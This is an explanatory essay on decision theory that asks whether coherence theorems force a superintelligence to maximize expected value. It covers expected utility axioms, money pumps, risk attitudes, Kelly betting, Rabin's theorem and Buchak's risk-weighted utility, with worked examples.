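# Do coherence theorems force a superintelligence to maximize expected value?

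## What the theorems prove and what they leave open

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Its standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which means assigning a number to each possible outcome, weighting the numbers by their probabilities, and choosing the option with the highest total. Since the 1940s, mathematicians have supported this rule with representation theorems, which show that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as though it were following the rule, whether or not it calculates anything. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that we should expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, to act like an expected utility maximizer because it would have removed its own inconsistencies.

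The theorems concern only expected utility, which is different from expected value. That forecast therefore doesn't imply that such a machine would risk a civilization on a coin toss whenever the average payoff was slightly favorable.

### Prospects, value and utility

A prospect, or gamble, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing is a prospect with one outcome, which has probability 1. The expected value of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of some amount, such as dollars, galaxies or lives. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second option saves ten people in expectation (0.01 × 1,000), but it will probably save nobody.

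The arithmetic of gambling began with expected value. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea to letters between Fermat and Pascal in 1654, in which the thing to average was money. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed averaging utility instead, partly because a fixed sum seems to bring less satisfaction the more money a person already has. A utility function *u* assigns a number to every outcome. If a prospect X yields outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

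EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Early utilitarians took utility to be a real quantity in the mind, such as pleasure. The modern theorems instead construct utilities from an agent's preferences, without assuming that any such quantity exists.

### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in 1944. It takes probabilities as given and concerns preferences between prospects. X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. pX + (1−p)Z is the prospect that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The four axioms hold for all prospects X, Y and Z.

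| Axiom | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two prospects, ties allowed. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | A small enough chance of the worst prospect does not spoil the best one, and a small enough chance of the best does not redeem the worst. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |
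| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. | X ≻ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any p above 0 |

Philosophers have disputed all of the axioms, though transitivity least. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, since an agent may be unable to honestly rank far-fetched options it will never face. Continuity seems wrong when one of the outcomes is death, because many people feel that £10 is not worth any chance of dying, however small. But Stefánsson observes that the same people would presumably risk being hit by a car to cross a street and pick up a £10 note they had dropped.

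The proof relies heavily on the independence axiom. Carlsmith motivates the axiom with a coin toss. Heads produces a world of flowers, and tails produces either puppies or mud, whichever the agent picked beforehand. The flowers are equally likely whatever the agent picks, so its feelings about flowers shouldn't affect its choice between puppies and mud.

The theorem proves that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) is greater than EU(Y). This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions that represent the agent's preferences in this way are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

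The proof constructs *u* from the agent's preferences between gambles. In Carlsmith's example, an agent prefers puppies to frogs, frogs to flowers and flowers to mud. The best outcome, puppies, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, mud, gets 0. The utility of frogs is the chance of puppies (with mud otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as frogs for certain. If that chance is 80%, the utility of frogs is 0.8. If the agent finds flowers exactly as good as a 10% chance of puppies, the utility of flowers is 0.1.

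So the numbers describe the gambles the agent is willing to take. A bolder agent with the same ranking might give up its frogs for a 30% chance of puppies. Its utility for frogs would then be 0.3, and it would satisfy the axioms just as well as the cautious one.

The uniqueness clause allows a utility function to be rescaled in the way Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, by moving the zero and changing the size of a degree. Saying that one outcome has twice the utility of another is therefore meaningless, because moving the zero changes the ratio. Ratios between differences in utility stay the same. For the cautious agent, the step from mud to frogs is 0.8 and the step from frogs to puppies is 0.2, and the first is four times the second on every permitted scale. Thoma notes that these ratios can capture the curvature of a utility function. Since rescaling cannot bend a straight line or straighten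 a curve, the shape of the curve is a real feature of the agent's preferences, and the axioms do not determine it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent knows the odds, as with a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage removed that restriction in 1954. He began with preferences over acts, where an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and derived both a probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes. The intuition is that an agent that would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on drawing a red ball, for the same prize, must think rain is more likely. A condition called the sure-thing principle plays the role of the independence axiom. As Thoma explains, the theorem requires a very rich set of imaginary acts, including one that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse arrives tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia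 of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* also record the objection that the derived probabilities and utilities may differ from the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Over any limited range of dollars or galaxies, Savage's theorem leaves the shape of the utility curve as open as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does.

### A money pump

The theorem by itself gives no reason to obey the axioms. The usual reason is the money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example set in 1955. A professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the first offers more prestige for only a little less money, but prefers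 C to A because C pays so much more. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, which leaves the professor with the original contract and $60 poorer.

A professor who knows the dean's plan can escape this version by reasoning backwards. At the last step, the professor would pay to trade B for A. Accepting B at the middle step therefore means ending up with A and less money, which is worse than C, so the professor takes C and stops there.

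Gustafsson repairs the pump by putting the payment first. The dean begins by offering to let the professor pay $20 to keep A and end the trading. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the professor refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The professor can work out that they would accept the last offer, since they prefer C to A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept B. The opening choice is then between A less $20 and B. As long as having A rather than B is worth more than $20 to the professor, they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

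The professor might protest that "A" and "A after turning down C" are different outcomes, so the preferences were never circular. Thoma reports the worry that descriptions this fine could excuse any behavior, and a fix from the philosopher John Broome, which treats two outcomes as distinct only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. Without some rule like this, the axioms exclude very little.

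Gustafsson finds convincing money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something short of one for continuity. *There are no coherence theorems*, however, argues that none of the theorems usually cited has the conclusion about dominated strategies that people attribute to it, and *On The Independence Axiom* argues that dropping independence does not make an agent exploitable.

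Even if every money pump works, avoiding them places only a modest constraint on the professor's preferences. The three contracts can be strictly ranked in six ways without a cycle, and any of the six protects the professor from the dean. The pumps don't determine which contract the professor ought to like best.

### Where attitudes to risk come in

An agent that satisfies the axioms is neutral to risk in its own utility. As Stefánsson points out, it is indifferent between any lottery with an expected utility of x and a sure outcome whose utility is x. This is close to true by definition, given how the proof constructs utilities, so it can't be used to predict which bets the agent will take. The agent need not be neutral to risk in the outcomes themselves. It can avoid risk in wealth, seek it, or avoid it over one range of wealth and seek it over another. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Savage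 used a utility curve of this mixed kind to explain why some people both insure their houses and visit casinos.

An agent can maximize expected utility without maximizing expected resources. Suppose a charity cares only about how many lives it saves, and its utility is that number. Its first $1 million buys the cheapest cures and saves 100 people, while a second million would save only 10 more. If the charity must choose between $1 million for certain and an even chance of $2 million or nothing, the options have the same expected value in dollars, but the sure million saves 100 people and the gamble saves 55 on average. The charity therefore takes the sure million. It is neutral to risk in lives, and its aversion to risk in dollars comes entirely from the falling return on money. Describing an agent as an expected value maximizer is therefore incomplete without specifying what is being valued,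 such as dollars or lives.

The shape of an agent's utility curve over a quantity determines its attitude to risk in that quantity. If the curve is concave, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, and the agent is risk-averse. If it is linear, every unit adds the same utility and the agent is risk-neutral. If it is convex, each unit adds more than the last and the agent is risk-seeking.

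Suppose three agents can each choose between a certain $40 and a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. The expected value of the toss is $50. The last column of the table gives each agent's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values exactly as much as the toss.

| Agent | Utility of $x | Utility of a sure $40 | Expected utility of the toss | Choice | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
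| Anna | x (linear) | 40 | 50 | Toss | $50 |
| Boris | √x (concave) | 6.3 | 5 | Sure $40 | $25 |
| Clara | x² (convex) | 1,600 | 5,000 | Toss | about $71 |

All three satisfy every axiom, yet Anna and Boris choose differently. If the sure sum rises to $60, Anna takes it, while Clara still chooses the coin toss. No one can run a money pump on any of them, because each ranks all prospects by a single number, so their preferences cannot form a cycle.

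Boris's choice is not a dominated strategy, although an observer might call it wasteful because taking the $40 gives up $10 on average. A strategy is dominated if some alternative matches or beats it however things turn out. Tossing the coin does not dominate taking the $40, because when the coin lands badly, Boris has $40 and Anna has nothing. Coherence arguments rule out only dominated strategies, so they do not rule out Boris's choice.

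Economists measure how sharply a curve bends with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Pratt set out the measure in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a paper of 1964. At wealth w the coefficient is

A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w),

where u′ is the slope of the utility curve and u″ the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope cancels the arbitrary scale, so every permitted version of an agent's utility function gives the same coefficient. It is positive for a concave curve, zero for a straight line and negative for a convex curve.

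Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, derives the formula from a simple question: how much would an agent pay to be rid of a small gamble ε that neither gains nor loses on average? Call the payment a. Holding the gamble gives an expected utility of roughly u(w) + ½u″(w)·E[ε²], where E[ε²] is the variance of the gamble. Paying to avoid it gives roughly u(w) − u′(w)·a. Setting the two equal yields

a = ½ · A(w) · E[ε²].

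Boris's square-root curve has A(w) = 1/(2w), so he would pay about $2.50 to avoid a coin toss for plus or minus $100 if he had $1,000 in the bank, and about 25 cents if he had $10,000. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) has the curve u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). Its coefficient is α, a fixed positive number, so its attitude to a given bet does not depend on its wealth.

Some philosophers doubt that the curvature of a utility function captures caution about risk. In the course chapter *Risk*, Schwarz finds it strange to equate the two, since someone who loves the thrill of a gamble could still value each extra penny less than the last, and someone who values every penny equally might still avoid risks. Lara Buchak has developed this idea into a rival theory that represents attitudes to risk separately from utility. Economists have traditionally replied that the utility function only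 has to reproduce an agent's choices, whatever the psychology behind them. That reply is fair when forecasting what a machine will do, as long as the machine obeys the axioms.

### The argument about AI

Steve Omohundro brought the theorems into the discussion of advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He gave his reasoning in a talk the same year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Markets and natural selection push agents toward rationality, but only where competitors are already exploiting their weaknesses. A machine inspecting its own design would consider every weakness that anyone might ever exploit, and would have a reason to remove each one unless doing so took too many resources. In the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent.

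Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, made the case with small examples, including a diner who pays a penny to switch pizza toppings and ends up back with the original one. He concluded that if people cannot catch a powerful AI in a dominated strategy, it will look to them like an agent with consistent probabilities and utilities. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits both writers with inspiring the general argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if maximizing expected utility.

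The forecast may not follow. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer, partly because real agents can only approximate one. Even if the forecast is right, it does not settle the AI's attitude to risk. In Omohundro's statement of the theorem, the agent maximizes expected utility for "some utility function", and Anna and Boris both have one. Yudkowsky says explicitly that expected utility differs from expected dollars, and that a gain of $5 million should not count for exactly five times as much as a gain of $1 million. We can conclude that a coherent machine would bet everything on a slightly favorable coin only if we also assume that its utility is linear, or at least not very concave, in what is at stake.

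If the dollars in the table were galaxies, a superintelligence could choose between forty for certain and a coin toss for a hundred. The axioms permit either choice. If anything settles it, it must be something other than the axioms: what the machine wants and how far extra resources serve it, whether the offer comes once or many times, an upper limit on its utility, or the habits its training leaves behind. The theorems leave open which of these would determine how much risk a superintelligence would take when a whole civilization is at stake, and whether they would make it bold or careful.

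## A repeated double-or-nothing bet on the whole world

Suppose an agent controls everything of value in the world, an amount w, and someone offers it a bet with a 51% chance of doubling its holding and a 49% chance of losing all of it. On average the bet leaves the agent with 1.02w, so the odds are slightly in its favor. Whether it should accept depends on the shape of its utility curve.

### The lowest acceptable chance of winning

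An agent with utility function u accepts a chance p of winning if p·u(2w) + (1−p)·u(0) is greater than u(w). Setting the two sides equal gives the threshold:

p = [u(w) − u(0)] / [u(2w) − u(0)].

For a square-root curve, this is √w/√(2w), which comes to 1/√2 whatever w is.

| Utility of w | Lowest acceptable chance | Answer at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.25 | Accept |
| w | 0.5 | Accept |
| √w | about 0.71 | Refuse |
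| 1 − e^(−αw) (CARA) | 1/(1 + e^(−αw)) | Accept only if αw is below about 0.04 |
| log w | never accepts | Refuse |

The CARA agent's attitude to a bet of fixed size doesn't depend on its wealth, but here it stakes everything it owns, so a richer agent faces a bigger bet. It needs a 73% chance of winning when αw is 1 and a 99.3% chance when αw is 5.

The logarithmic agent refuses the bet at any odds because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This violates the continuity axiom, because even the tiniest chance of losing everything outweighs any prize. The violation disappears if a loss leaves the agent with any amount at all. If it kept a millionth of its holding after a loss, it would accept the bet when the chance of winning was above about 95%.

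With that small repair, all five agents are coherent, and no one can money-pump any of them. Someone who finds the first agent reckless or the last one timid is objecting to what the agent wants, and the axioms don't support that objection.

### A hundred rounds

Now suppose the offer comes 100 times in a row, always for everything. The linear agent accepts every time, because each round multiplies its expected holding by 1.02. Over 100 rounds its expected holding grows by a factor of 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2. But it has anything left only if it wins all 100 rounds, which has a probability of 0.51¹⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10³⁰. In that case it owns 2¹⁰⁰ times what it started with, or roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ worlds, and this one outcome accounts for all of its expected holding.

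Taking every bet is consistent with the agent's own preferences, even though it looks self-defeating. When the agent compares plans before the first round, stopping after k rounds gives it an expected 1.02ᵏ worlds, which is largest when k is 100. If it survives 60 rounds, it will still want to continue, so its later choices never undo its earlier plan. The plan isn't dominated either. Refusing at the outset would almost always leave the agent better off, but if all 100 bets won, refusing would leave it with about 10³⁰ times less, and a linear utility function counts that outcome in full.

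Repeating the bet doesn't make it acceptable to the cautious agents. Each round multiplies the square-root agent's expected utility by 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, so the agent values a package of 100 rounds far less than a single round. Many separate small bets can make the total more predictable, but that doesn't help here because every round stakes everything and one loss ends the betting.

### Bankman-Fried's answer

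In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen put this bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was giving away much of his fortune. Cowen first asked whether a Benthamite (someone who wants the greatest total happiness) should be risk-neutral in social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing.

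Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact. Otherwise, people might eventually have colonized the second Earth anyway, and the copy would not double the value. Cowen told him to hold that constant and asked whether repeated play wouldn't leave them with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." (The St. Petersburg game is a puzzle about a gamble with an infinite expected payoff.) He never gave a plain yes, but his reply is hard to read as anything but a defense of continuing to play.

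He was right to question whether value is linear in Earths. If two Earths are exactly twice as good as one, and the agent is risk-neutral in welfare, then it should accept the bet, and the "enormously valuable existence" is the run of 100 wins. The weak point is risk neutrality, because someone could care only about total welfare, have a utility function that is concave in it, and refuse the bet without being inconsistent.

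The bet came up again after FTX collapsed. Weiss (2023) reported that Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, testified at trial that Bankman-Fried would be happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made it "twice as good." Taken literally, that goes a little beyond risk neutrality, since a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent to the flip. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, passed on a report that Judge Kaplan had called Bankman-Fried a man willing to flip a coin on "the continued existence of life on earth." But the judge also said that Alameda was spending customers' money, which was not Bankman-Fried's to use, and that is wrong whatever the shape of one's utility curve.

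### The Kelly rule

Cowen's game allows only two stakes, everything and nothing. An agent that can stake part of its holding can use Kelly's rule to choose how much. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over an unreliable private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. Betting everything each time would maximize expected capital, but Kelly thought this "little comfort" because a gambler who continued indefinitely would go broke with probability one.

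Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of current capital on every bet. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In the long run the share of wins settles at p, so the logarithm of capital grows per bet by

G = p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f).

G is largest where its slope is zero, which is where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

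f = 2p − 1.

With a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2% of everything the agent has. If the agent bets that share each round and wins 51 of 100 rounds, it ends up about 2% richer. At that pace, it would take some 3,500 rounds to double its holding. Its expected holding grows only 1.04-fold over 100 rounds, compared with 7.2-fold for the agent that bets everything. If it staked more than roughly 4% each round, its holding would shrink in a typical long run.

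Kelly's rule maximizes the expected logarithm of capital at each bet, which also maximizes the long-run growth rate. A Kelly bettor therefore behaves exactly like an agent with logarithmic utility. But Kelly said he used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, which lets the law of large numbers apply, and not because of how the gambler values money. He said that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximize expected value.

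Kelly also showed that, with probability one, his gambler will eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades for a point close to that concession. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), a reprint of a 1971 paper, he agreed that the growth maximizer is "virtually certain" to end up richer in a long sequence, but denied that this makes the strategy optimal for any finite number of rounds, however large. An agent need not have long-run growth as its goal. If its utility is the square root of final wealth, for example, a different stake gives it higher expected utility. Samuelson made the case again in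 a 1979 paper, *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), where he granted that the growth maximizer would beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars."

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, works through an example from Samuelson's letters. A stock either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. An investor named Dick, whose utility is logarithmic, keeps half his wealth in the stock. Tom, whose utility is the square root of his wealth, puts in everything. Harriet, the most cautious of the three, has utility −1/w, where w is her wealth, and puts in two-ninths. Over enough rounds, Dick is almost sure to finish richer than both Tom and Harriet.

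Tom would do worse by his own standards if he copied Dick. He values one round of his own strategy as highly as a sure $1.56 for each dollar he has, but he values a round of Dick's at only $1.41, a tenth less. The loss compounds, so over ten rounds Dick's strategy is worth about a third as much to Tom as his own. The longer they play, the worse copying Dick is for Tom, even though Dick becomes more certain to win the race.

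In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) find that expected utility generally depends on outcomes whose probability shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. Logarithmic utility is the exception, since a logarithmic agent plans for the typical run. An agent whose utility is some other power of wealth bets as a Kelly bettor would with different beliefs about the odds. With the 51% coin, their formula implies that the square-root agent stakes about 4% of its wealth, the Kelly stake for a 52% coin. Harriet stakes 1%, as if the coin came up 50.5% of the time. The linear agent stakes everything, as a Kelly bettor would if it were sure to win.

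The best reply to Paul Samuelson comes from Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes. Samuelson's argument assumes that the utility of final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer. If the utility of the achieved growth rate stays the same instead, the Kelly rule is optimal in the limit. This is correct, but it justifies the rule only for someone who already has that goal, so it doesn't refute Samuelson. Ziemba accepts that Samuelson was right in theory and defends Kelly betting for its results. In one of his simulations, with 1,000 runs of 700 favorable bets each, the Kelly bettor's money grew more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but in the worst run $1,000 shrank to $18.

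The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify the rule without appealing to anyone's goals. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he replaces the average over possible outcomes with the average growth of one gambler's wealth over time, and complains that people can use arbitrary utility functions to excuse recklessness. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* objects that Peters's own method is arbitrary at a critical step, because he picks whichever transformation makes the mathematics work out.

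The dispute matters less for an agent that already owns the world. A fund manager competing for clients has good reason to want to end up ahead of other investors. An agent with no rivals would maximize its growth rate only if it cared about that rate for its own sake, and the coherence axioms don't require that.

### Reading the curve from small bets

Since so much depends on the curve, it would be useful to measure it just by watching which small bets an agent takes. A theorem in Rabin (2000), *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, makes this look unpromising. It shows that if an expected utility maximizer is cautious about small bets only because its utility curve is concave, then it must be absurdly cautious about large ones. The theorem assumes only that the curve rises and is concave. All the bets below are 50–50.

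| If the agent always refuses to risk | then it always refuses to risk |
|---|---|
| $10 to gain $11 | $100 to gain any sum |
| $100 to gain $101 | $10,000 to gain any sum |
| $100 to gain $105 | $2,000 to gain any sum |
| $100 to gain $110 | $1,000 to gain any sum |
| $1,000 to gain $1,050 | $20,000 to gain any sum |

In the first row, refusing the bet at wealth W means that the next $11 adds no more utility than the last $10, so on average each dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 of each dollar lost. Because the curve is concave, the dollar at W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 of the dollar at W − 10. If the agent also refuses the bet when it is $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by another factor of 10/11, and so on for each further $21. After 42 steps, covering $882, a dollar is worth less than a fiftieth of what it was. The real decline is faster, and Rabin puts the dollar at W + 880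 at no more than 1/2,000 of the dollar at W − 10. All the dollars the agent could ever gain therefore add up to a limited amount of utility, while each further dollar lost takes away more utility than the one before, so past a certain size of loss, no prize is big enough to make up for it.

A similar result holds even if the agent refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Suppose it turns down a chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever it has less than $350,000, and we know only that its utility curve isn't convex above that. Rabin calculates that with $340,000 it will refuse to risk $4,000 for a gain of $635,670.

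Many people would refuse a coin flip that could lose them $100 or win them $110, but hardly any would refuse one that could lose them $1,000 or win them $1 billion. Rabin concludes that their caution about small sums must come from something other than the diminishing value of extra money. His main candidate is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss from the status quo more than one enjoys an equal gain. People also tend to judge each bet in isolation. Someone who ignored this and fitted a CARA curve to a person who only just refuses the $100 bet would get an α of about 0.0009. With that α, a person with $10,000 would need a 99.99% chance of winning before going double or nothing.

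Later papers offer ways around the theorem, but these don't make small bets a better guide to large ones. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) drops the assumption that the agent accepts the stated odds. Someone who refuses a bet on a "fair" coin may doubt that the coin is fair, and the refusal then implies only that they would also refuse more extreme and less desirable bets. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), loss aversion varies with the range of the gamble, so an agent can refuse every small bet and still accept a large one if the prize is big enough. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) adds that when choices are noisy, the more risk-averse of two people may pick the safer option less often.

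An agent's apparent ease with small bets is also a poor basis for predicting how it would treat large ones. Suppose four agents each have $1 million, and someone offers each a fair coin toss that would cost them $100 if they lose. The agent with a squared utility curve would need a prize of at least $99.99 to accept, the linear agent $100, the square-root agent $100.005, and the logarithmic agent $100.01. The squared-utility and logarithmic agents differ by only two cents on this bet, but if they were offered double or nothing on everything they have, the squared-utility agent would accept a 25% chance of winning and the logarithmic agent would refuse at any odds.

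## Allais's lottery choices and Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Every agent discussed so far obeys the independence axiom, so its attitude to risk comes entirely from the shape of its utility function. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people find sensible but that don't both maximize expected utility under any utility function.

### Allais's two choices

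Suppose a lottery has 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely to be drawn. The first choice is between the sure million and the mixed lottery, and the second is between the 11% chance and the 10% chance.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed lottery | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 11% chance | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
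| 10% chance | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. According to Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, they usually reason that the sure million has a much better worst case than the mixed lottery. In the second choice, they reason, the worst case is nothing either way, so they might as well go for the bigger prize at nearly the same odds.

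This pattern violates independence. Within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so under the axiom those tickets should not affect the decision. The two choices are identical on the other 11 tickets.

The algebra confirms that no utilities can help. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. An expected utility maximizer prefers the sure million to the mixed lottery only if

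u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

It prefers the 10% chance to the 11% chance only if

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, which simplifies to 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

The two conditions contradict each other.

People who make Allais's choices may be making a mistake. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that once a sure million is on offer, people treat it as theirs and count ending up with nothing as a loss. Buchak agrees that this explains some of the choices, but not all. In a 1968 experiment by MacCrimmon, about 40% of the subjects made Allais's choices, and 80% judged the reasoning behind them more logical than the reasoning for independence (50% did in a second experiment). In 2003, Oliver used health outcomes instead of money, and 14 of 38 subjects followed Allais's pattern. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons like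 Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three mixed them. Seven people are too few to decide between the two explanations.

### Buchak's formula

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), keeps probabilities and utilities and adds a risk function r, which turns probabilities into decision weights. If a prospect has outcomes x₁ to xₙ, listed from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

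REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since it will get at least that much. It then adds each step up in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far. The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, possible gains above the worst case count for less than their probability, and the agent is risk-averse in utility itself, which no expected utility maximizer can be. If r is concave, as √p is, those gains count for more and the agent is risk-seeking. (With utility curves it is the other way round, and concave means averse.)

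Buchak's own example sets the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 1 and 2, with r(p) = p².

| Option | Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed lottery | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

REU gives both of Allais's choices. Expected utility with the same numbers favors the mixed lottery and the 10% chance of $5 million. If the utility of $5 million is below 1.1, expected utility favors the sure million, but also the 11% chance of $1 million. With r(p) = p², REU gives the Allais pattern whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99.

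The formula accounts for Allais's choices because a one-percentage-point drop in probability matters more to this agent near certainty than at low probabilities. When the chance of getting at least $1 million falls from 100% to 99%, the weight the agent gives that prospect falls by 0.0199, compared with only 0.0021 when the chance falls from 11% to 10%.

Buchak also proved a representation theorem. *Buchak on risk and rationality*, a blog post, explains that an agent satisfies her axioms if and only if it ranks options by REU. The agent's preferences then determine its probabilities and risk function uniquely, and its utilities up to the usual rescaling. The theory therefore separates how much an agent values each outcome from how it weighs the worst case against the best.

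### How this differs from a concave curve

A convex risk function, unlike a concave utility curve, makes an agent cautious even when each extra dollar brings the same utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these equally likely. She would maximize expected utility by going to the second reserve, where the expected number is 50. But if her risk function is r(p) = p², the second reserve has a risk-weighted value of only 25, so she chooses the first.

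An observer could easily confuse the two sources of caution. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² assigns the value p²x to a bet that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing. The square-root agent assigns it p√x. Since p²x is the square of p√x, both agents rank such bets in the same order, and both need about a 71% chance of winning before they accept a double-or-nothing bet on the world.

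The two agents choose differently when a loss would still leave them with some money. If each has $10,000 and faces a coin toss to win or lose $100, the square-root agent would pay about 25 cents to avoid it, while the risk-weighted agent would pay $50. The risk-weighted agent would pay half the stake no matter how small the stake or how rich the agent.

Rabin's theorem about small bets therefore doesn't apply to this agent. It accepts a 50–50 bet only if it could win more than three times what it could lose. Much as people do, it refuses to risk $100 to gain $110 but will risk $1,000 to gain $1 billion. With r(p) = √p instead, an agent with the same linear utility would pay up to about 41 cents to toss a coin for plus or minus $1. It would also accept a bet that either doubles the world's value or reduces it to nothing, as long as the chance of doubling is above 25%.

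Ahmed, in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, thinks the theory is wrong to give up a principle of rational choice. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option to another after learning that some event had happened, and would like it at least as well as the other after learning that it hadn't, you should prefer it now. The agent in Buchak's example violates this principle. If it knew that one of the last 11 tickets would come up, it would turn down the sure million for the mixed lottery, which would then offer a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth about 1.65. If it knew that one of the first 89 would come up, it would be indifferent. Knowing neither, it takes the sure million.

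Buchak accepts only a weaker principle, which applies when one option is at least as good on every ticket. The sure million pays more on ticket 100 and the lottery pays more on tickets 90–99, so the weaker principle doesn't rank them. The reversal becomes a practical problem when the agent chooses in stages, because it may learn something between choices.

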